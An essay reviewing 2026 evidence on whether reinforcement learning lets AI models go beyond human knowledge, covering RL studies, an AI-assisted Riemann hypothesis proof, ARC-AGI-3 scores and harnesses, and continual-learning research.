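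The researchers allowed only 256 tokens per answer, too few to solve the harder puzzles one replacement at a time. On the two hardest of five difficulty levels, the original model solved no puzzles in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve some of them within 16 attempts. It had developed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid.

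Training the model to copy its own successful attempts improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but progress then stalled. The model learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that did no harm. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

The same thing happened in a language model with 4 billion weights that learned to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, using 16 attempts each. Its starting version rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut in seven of nine circuits, though nobody had shown it the shortcut or required it to use one.

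The token limit made these problems hard, and with more tokens the original models might have solved many of them by longer methods. Yang's method would probably attribute much of the gain to finishing within the limit. Still, the shortcuts were new procedures, and mathematicians build up their subject in much the same way when they turn a long argument into a reusable lemma.

An example helps to reconcile these studies. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a base model has a 10% chance of choosing correctly at each one. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.1^20, so it would need about a hundred billion billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model completes the proof about 12% of the time. The base model could already take every step, as Yang found, but in practice it could not complete the proof. Sharpening can therefore produce new abilities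 when a task is long enough, but most of the problems in these tests are short.

Agents are a natural place to look for this effect because they act in many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. On these, the base model did slightly better than the trained model with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model did better with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics.

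The lead is small. The results differed on only six of the 100 questions, five of them in the trained agent's favour, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The comparison with imitation, in which another copy of the model learned from expert searches on the same 200 practice questions, is more convincing. The agent that learned by trial and error solved nine test questions that this copy couldn't, and failed only one that the copy solved. *KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improved search agents however many attempts they were given, and that they began to solve questions they had always failed, though those questions came from the training set.

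Because a model learns nothing from questions it always fails, Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write out solutions to about 20 borderline problems in each round, before the usual reinforcement learning. After three rounds, this method had raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. A little outside teaching can therefore help a model solve problems it would never learn to solve through practice alone. This supports combining human or machine teaching with experience, and casts some doubt on Ineffable Intelligence's plan to start with no human data.

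### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A more direct test of whether a model can go beyond human knowledge is whether it discovers something nobody knew. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recounts how quickly this happened in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. The company solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

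The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard smooth formula gives about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or at least a new connection between distant areas.

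Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, since a proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Several separately written programs then checked every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both this result and a broader one that the proof also covers, and later confirmed a shortened version of 76,000 lines.

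How much Alpöge and Claude each contributed is less certain. The main account is Alpöge's own, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It covers about six weeks, starting with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related, easier version of the hypothesis. It needed a substitute for a feature that whole numbers lack, and Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a suggestion that Alpöge thinks will astonish other mathematicians. He counts tens of such moments and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish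 line". He has also said that he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof depends on.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it still seems fair to say that Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the mathematics needed. Credit for the Navier–Stokes work is similarly hard to divide. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents built on earlier human research and asks what should count as an AI discovery. Few human discoveries would count either if building on earlier research ruled them out.

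The proof is very strong evidence against the claim that a system that starts by imitating people can't go beyond what people know. Nobody had written down a proof for Claude to imitate. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035 for one, though people might have found one before long. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different proof, which he says is far from ready.

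The proof doesn't show that imitation is enough, because Claude is a reasoning model that has practised by trial and error, and it could check its work in Lean. Silver and Sutton argued for much the same combination in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, with AlphaProof as their example. The result counts more heavily against their later view that language models are the wrong starting point. The proof relies on so many published theorems that Rubinstein has begun a census of them, and Claude knew that literature largely because it had trained on it.

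The proof also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught Claude new steps or made it reliable enough to combine steps it already knew, since nobody appears to have published a comparison with its base model. This may not matter much for the question of human data, because even if training only made existing abilities more reliable, the result was a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

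### Work that no program can check

Sutton can still reply that mathematics is a special case, since most work has no automatic checker like Lean. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the task of improving AI. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction because nobody can definitely test a wedding plan in advance.

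AI is making more work testable. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. Such translations let a program check reasoning that previously only specialists could judge. But this applies only to mathematics, where everyone already agrees on what a correct answer is.

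How much reinforcement learning helps with other work depends largely on whether skills that a model practises on checkable problems carry over. Nearly all of the 20 models in Yang's study had practised almost entirely on mathematics, but Yang also tested them on physics. In all 16 cases where the base model had enough tokens to finish, the trained model was more reliable at physics, by about three percentage points on average. Unlike most contest mathematics, physics requires the solver to decide first which principle applies and which effects to ignore. The base models got 85% to 91% of their finished answers right on a standard mathematics test but only 21% to 56% on physics.

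So practice in mathematics helps elsewhere, though modestly, and mainly by making models more dependable. Physics problems have definite answers too, so transfer from mathematics to physics is between two checkable subjects. Practice in mathematics also doesn't seem to supply missing knowledge of physics. Yang separately trained a model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of giving it the correct set-up during training. None clearly improved its performance on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Transfer can also fail altogether, as when Zhai and colleagues found that practice at searching documents had no net effect on mathematics. After training, the agent solved three problems it had failed before and failed three it had solved.

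These are small models, and the leading models have practised on far more varied tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in Epoch AI's tests based on Epoch's own office work. That is high for tasks that only a person can judge, so some of the skill must carry over or come from other training. Models of the same generation still score much higher in mathematics.

Developers can try to replace the missing checker with grades from people or other models. People grade slowly and may reward work that only looks good. Models are faster, but Epoch found that they are biased towards their own work, and a model trained on such grades could become more confident without improving.

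The Riemann proof shows how much a checker matters. Lean can check whether an argument is valid but not whether a person can follow it. Alpöge says a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the November 22 draft still lacked full proofs of thirteen assumptions it needed. Human mathematicians often take years to present a new result clearly, so a delay of a few weeks is not a failure. But the models had produced a valid proof before any person or machine had explained it properly.

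## Whether models can learn an unfamiliar environment while acting in it

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 so that knowledge from reading would help as little as possible. The benchmark consists of 135 short computer games that come with no instructions and don't state their rules or goal, so a player has to work these out by playing. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can store what it learns about a game only in its context or notes.

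In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, one had scored 99.9%, but people disagree about how much of the gain came from the model itself.

### The games

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out what each action does. Nothing moves until the player acts. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply.

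Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random key presses occasionally complete it, and later levels combine several mechanics. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

The designers assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, shapes can rotate, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

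The public can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models and reserves the remaining 55 for its annual competition. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones should help only a little.

### What people scored

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. It kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level the first time they saw it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that most people can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only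 2 of 14 finished another.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a human baseline for the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

According to ARC Prize's scoring guide, a model that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 earns 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 would earn 1%. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. A model can earn at most 115% on a level, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the total. To save money, ARC Prize ends runs in its tests of leading models after five times the human number of actions, so in those tests a completed level earns at least about 4% and a slower solution earns nothing.

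Later levels count for more. The weight of each level is its number, as in this invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **47%** | **15** | **7** |

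The model finished four levels out of five, three of them as efficiently as a person, and scored less than half.

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, because a single lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together the changes added about half a point to scores.

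The pseudonymous critic momom2 objects that the metric guarantees high scores for humans and penalizes anything below the baseline, which makes it close to a pass-or-fail test of matching the best person. The first point is fair, because players who gave up don't affect the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%, so a reader who assumes an ordinary person scores 100% will underrate a model that scores 50%. The second point is exaggerated, because the baseline is the median finisher, not the best person, and a model can earn substantial partial credit.

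### From below 1% to 100%

The scores below come from the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The two columns show scores from two harnesses, which differ in what a model can remember between moves.

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
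| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March scores were worse than they look, because a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would have scored higher, at roughly 2% to 5%. The models of the time must usually have failed the easy opening level or wasted a lot of moves on it.

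The most recent standard scores come from ARC Prize's December 4 results, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. Its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above 81.2%. The ranking depends on the harness, because GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without it.

### What the harness lets a model remember

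ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it wanted to measure models rather than the ingenuity of the engineers who build harnesses for them. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that a specially built harness contains human strategies that work on some games and don't carry over to others.

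In July OpenAI found that the minimal harness itself seriously affected performance. A reasoning model thinks privately before each move, and the harness deleted that thinking as soon as the model moved. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some short comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen takes about 4,100 characters, so the history held at most the last 40 or so screens.

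OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI sells access to these settings and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found an even larger gap.

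François Chollet responded that he still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September, the foundation has published scores for both its standard harness and a provider adapter. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the company's own compaction.

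The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because a human tester remembers what she was just thinking without writing it down. The standard harness tests the skill of deciding what someone with no memory of the game will need to know to continue it. People seldom need this skill in a ten-minute game, but they do when they hand over work at the end of a shift. The wholesaler's assistant needs it too, because its file must contain whatever the next session requires. For that kind of work, 62.7% may be the more relevant number.

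ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance. In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was that the harness discarded its hidden reasoning.

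Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly points out that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, uses scores from the two different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's role. In the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. When OpenAI gave Sol much the same help with memory that Astra had in the adapter, Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The better model and the better memory both made a large difference.

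Other groups have added much more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and another of its projects, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), raised Sol's from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80%, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the total. ARC Prize also disregards scores on the public games, because anyone can tune a system for games they can see. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Still, the NVIDIA and Zeng results suggest that models older than Astra could learn many of these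 games without any change to their weights if someone gave them a good method.

### Levels won for the wrong reasons

In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games to find out why two of the best models of the time were failing. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes three common mistakes.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never connected the two actions, and it scored zero.

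The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves testing rules that didn't apply. Prior knowledge hurt its play in this case, much as Sutton says it tends to.

The third mistake matters most for learning from experience. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions by acting on the false theory that clicking moved its character to a new place. The level could be finished despite this error. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept its theory, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. An agent that relies on whatever has earned a reward can learn the wrong lesson from success, whether it stores the lesson in notes or in its weights.

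The two models failed in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirror images, it noticed the reflection but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's findings about the harness suggest that GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening questions it had already answered because it lost its reasoning after every move. Forgetting explains Opus's mistakes much less well, because Opus kept its theory when it should have discarded it.

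The problem persisted after those models. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (October 2026) describes an agent that finished the first level of a game by treating some objects as boxes it could push, then failed the second level because it made the same assumption. At the start of each level, an agent has to decide which of the things it has learned apply to the whole game and which applied only to the previous level. An assistant faces the same decision when the wholesaler opens a second warehouse and nobody tells it whether the freight rule applies there.

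### What Astra did differently

Astra's notes were unusually short and exact. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which means extending the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retracting the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, and then shortening the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded which cell to click to rotate something. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

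Notes like these help with the first of the spring mistakes because they turn scattered observations into rules the model can plan with. They also save space, since a line of shorthand takes up a few dozen characters, compared with 4,100 for a screen.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code with a research harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one to predict how the patrols would move, and one to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The last program addresses the mistake Opus made in ka59, because an agent that checks its predictions can discover that its theory is wrong even while it is winning. Astra wrote that program to detect surprises so that it could correct itself, which doesn't fit Sutton's claim that language models are not surprised by what happens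 and don't change because of it.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought the systems would need far more exploration. Programs that search by brute force still do, but leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

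The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because models and the human testers had nearly opposite incentives. Models lose points for taking actions but not for thinking, so they can consider a position at length before acting. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many keys they pressed, and had about 20 minutes per game, so it often made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. Astra probably needs less experience than most people to learn one of these games, but the exact size of its lead is partly due to the different rules.

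### The competition entries

The foundation's annual competition, ARC Prize 2026, requires contestants to run their systems on limited hardware without an internet connection, which excludes the models in the table above. Contestants may build systems specifically for these games.

Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won the trial version in 2025 with a small neural network. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. These predictions guided its search, but it still relied on finding a solution by chance. By June 2026 the company had switched to a language model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running short programs. ARC Prize (2026) reports that this entry won the competition's mid-year prize, and that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it improvised. Tufa Labs won again in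 the final results with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gives the clearest account of how such a system learns. The paper describes another highly ranked entry, whose agents are built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics chip. Each agent tries a short batch of actions to test a guess about the rules, then records the result in files, with separate places for confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files remain when the context fills up and the agent has to start a fresh one. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

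One of the submitted versions did switch after six hours to weights that reinforcement learning had already improved, so practice before the test may have contributed. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together. The paper is still good evidence that a fairly small model can learn an unfamiliar game well using only its context and a set of files. The list of ruled-out guesses seems especially useful, because it guards against returning to old theories, as GPT-5.5 tends to do, and against keeping a bad one, as Opus tends to do. But Frieder, not the model, decided to keep such a list. An agent that invented this routine itself would show more of the intelligence that ARC Prize wants to measure.

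### How far the result reaches

ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns. In the spring the foundation wrote that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and it offered its data on human players as the "receipt" for its view that this had not happened yet. Astra then did better than those players. The foundation still doesn't call Astra AGI, which is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not be proof. But it can no longer use the human data as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

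The result also counts against an argument the foundation's researchers made in their April technical paper. They argued that a model's ability to reason depends on how much it knows about a subject, whereas a person's does not. They gave this as a main reason current models fell short of AGI. If the private games are as unfamiliar as the foundation intends, Astra has reasoned well about things it knew nothing about.

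The games may not have been so unfamiliar. The same paper explains how a developer could generate millions of puzzles in the style of a test, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions. The researchers believe something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code, in which 3 means green, although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test. Training on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 would be harder because a developer would have to invent whole games with new mechanics. The pages describing Astra's results don't establish whether OpenAI did this.

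Even if it did, Astra would still have had to learn each private game as it played, and Amodei expects varied practice to make that kind of learning possible. The sceptic's point is stronger against the word "efficiently", because the score doesn't count training.

It also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Computing costs usually fall, and few people would call a system unintelligent because it is expensive, so cost bears more on whether companies will use such systems than on whether the systems can learn.

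The most important limit is that the games are simpler than a job. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful observation can establish a rule. In an accounts department, a customer who pays late in March may pay on time in April, and it takes many observations to tell a habit from an accident. A game also confirms success at once by moving to the next level, while an employee may not find out for months, or ever, that a decision was wrong. Half of the human attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

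Finally, every game starts from scratch. A person who has played 50 of them has probably picked up some general tricks, but ARC Prize's score doesn't measure whether a model would play its fifty-first game any better than its first. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played and paired the recordings with runs by language models, calls for new tests in which learning has to accumulate and familiar assumptions turn out to be wrong. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will instead require systems to come up with new ideas.

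## Whether what a model learns in use can be made to last

GPT-6 Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, but an employee also has to retain what they learn through years of learning other things. The best-known obstacle to this for machines is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an old skill. A network that trains for a long time can also lose some of its ability to learn. And since no system can keep everything, it needs a way to select what to keep.

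### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Forgetting happens because the same weights are used for many tasks. For example, a tiny model might have two weights. Its answer to question A is their sum, which should be 2, and its answer to question B is the first weight alone, which should be 3. With both weights at 1, it gets A right and B wrong. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3, so the answer to A becomes 4. With weights of 3 and −1, the model would answer both questions correctly, and training that alternated between A and B would find those weights. Developers do something similar when they mix old data into new training, a method called replay, but they have to keep the old data and spend compute training on it again.

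Loss of plasticity means that old training makes new learning harder. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses. The pairs came from the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tasks did not get harder, but the network got worse at learning them. It classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and sometimes did worse.

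The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also resets a tiny fraction of its less-used units to random values at each step. This gives the network a steady supply of fresh units, and it kept learning for as long as they tested it. They also used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated ant to walk. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and by 20 million it failed every time, although its environment hadn't changed. Continual backpropagation, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented this decline.

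Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs continual random variation to stay plastic. Their ImageNet results don't quite support this, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Their experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting. In a test that added new image categories over time, they kept training the network on all the old ones to study plasticity by itself. Sutton, a co-author, now hopes to solve catastrophic forgetting at Oak Lab by building on the paper's algorithm, but it has mainly been shown to maintain plasticity.

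### The problems Lampinen thinks remain

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent decades on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Researchers mostly studied small networks learning many tasks, but larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks can adjust different weights. Pretraining reduces forgetting further. A network that fails an old task often still has much of the relevant knowledge in its earlier layers, and retraining the output layer can recover it.

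Lampinen also points out that developers train language models in several very different stages. If each stage wiped out the one before, the method wouldn't work.

That is persuasive about a few carefully planned stages, but updating a model every night for years on whatever its users happened to do would be much harder. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones. Researchers disagree even about the standard remedies. Lampinen lists layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, among the techniques that preserve plasticity. Dohare and colleagues, however, found that normalization made the loss of plasticity worse. They may have been looking at different types of normalization.

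Lampinen thinks the main remaining problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and may then understand the old ones better. A wholesaler's assistant that never forgot a billing rule, by contrast, might still take as long with its fiftieth customer as with its first. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks but can't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience ought to allow. They often learn well within the context, but nobody has a general method for carrying that learning into later work.

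Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods so that the model writes notes, retrieves them when needed and eventually trains on them. Or they might have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in its context and what it stores in its weights, since a brain changes over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Researchers have built early versions of both.

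### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, they give the model a passage and prompt it to list some implications. They then train a small add-on to the model's weights on the passage and the list, and test the model on questions without showing it the passage. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the researchers trained it to produce more like the one that led to the best score. They did this twice.

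The table shows how many questions a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly about new passages.

| What the model studied | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

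Training on the passage alone hardly helped, but training on a restatement of it did, and the model learned to write slightly better study material than the much larger GPT-4.1. It still got more than half the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues had chosen passages it could easily understand when the text was in its context. For a single fact like the freight rule, keeping the text in context would be simpler and more reliable.

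When the model studied one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell but did not collapse. The method is also slow, because judging each list means training the model and then testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Someone also has to supply the test, and a person who corrects an invoice would not normally write an exam about freight afterward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, but a model that had misunderstood the rule would probably repeat the mistake in its questions.

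### Parts that learn at different speeds

An ordinary language model has a fast memory and a frozen one. Its attention mechanism takes account of every new token, while the blocks that hold most of its knowledge do not change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose filling in the range between these extremes. Their design, called Hope, has a chain of blocks that update on different schedules:

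change in a block = the sum of the corrections from its last C tokens, made once every C tokens

Over 16,000 tokens, a block with C = 500 would change 32 times and one with C = 8,000 would change twice. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The slow block may still hold the lost information, and the design allows some of it to pass back to the fast block.

Behrouz and colleagues at Google tested this by having models study two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translate both into English. An ordinary model did much worse after studying them in sequence than when it studied either one alone. After studying both in sequence, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as the ordinary model had on each language alone.

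Hope did less well at exact recall. One test hides several labelled items in a long text and asks for one of them. At 16,000 tokens, a standard model scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%, while a variant that kept the standard attention mechanism scored 60.8%. The changing blocks therefore look more useful as an addition to the context than as a replacement for it.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The largest version that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. They agree that the problem of forgetting is not solved and think some forgetting is unavoidable, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information.

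If they are right, a system will always have to choose what to keep. Titans, an earlier Google design, updates a small memory module when events differ from its predictions. This rule is reasonable, but a clerk's typing error can be as unexpected as a new billing policy, and only the policy is worth remembering.

An update can also make a model worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026) further trained the planners that choose a self-driving car's path, using real driving logs and one type of situation at a time. In tests where the planner's decisions affected what happened next, no method measurably improved on the planner already in use. In a test more than ten times as large, every updated planner did worse than the original. Training on all the situations together recovered much of the loss but still did not beat the original.

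### What agents gain from a memory

Keeping lessons as text avoids this kind of damage, since adding a line to a file doesn't change the other lines. *CLIN* (2023) described an early agent that improved this way without any change to its weights. It wrote notes as it attempted simulated science tasks such as growing a plant, and notes from earlier tasks raised its first-try score on new tasks by 13 points.

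Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether such gains continue over a long series of related tasks. In one exercise from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names. It scores higher by making fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of its knowledge goes out of date. The researchers ran every system with its memory and again with a fresh start for each question, then calculated:

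gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had a gain of 25.4% across six subjects. For comparison, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%, because it picked up 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. The table compares the simple approach of keeping the whole history with using a notepad that the model edits as it goes.

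| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

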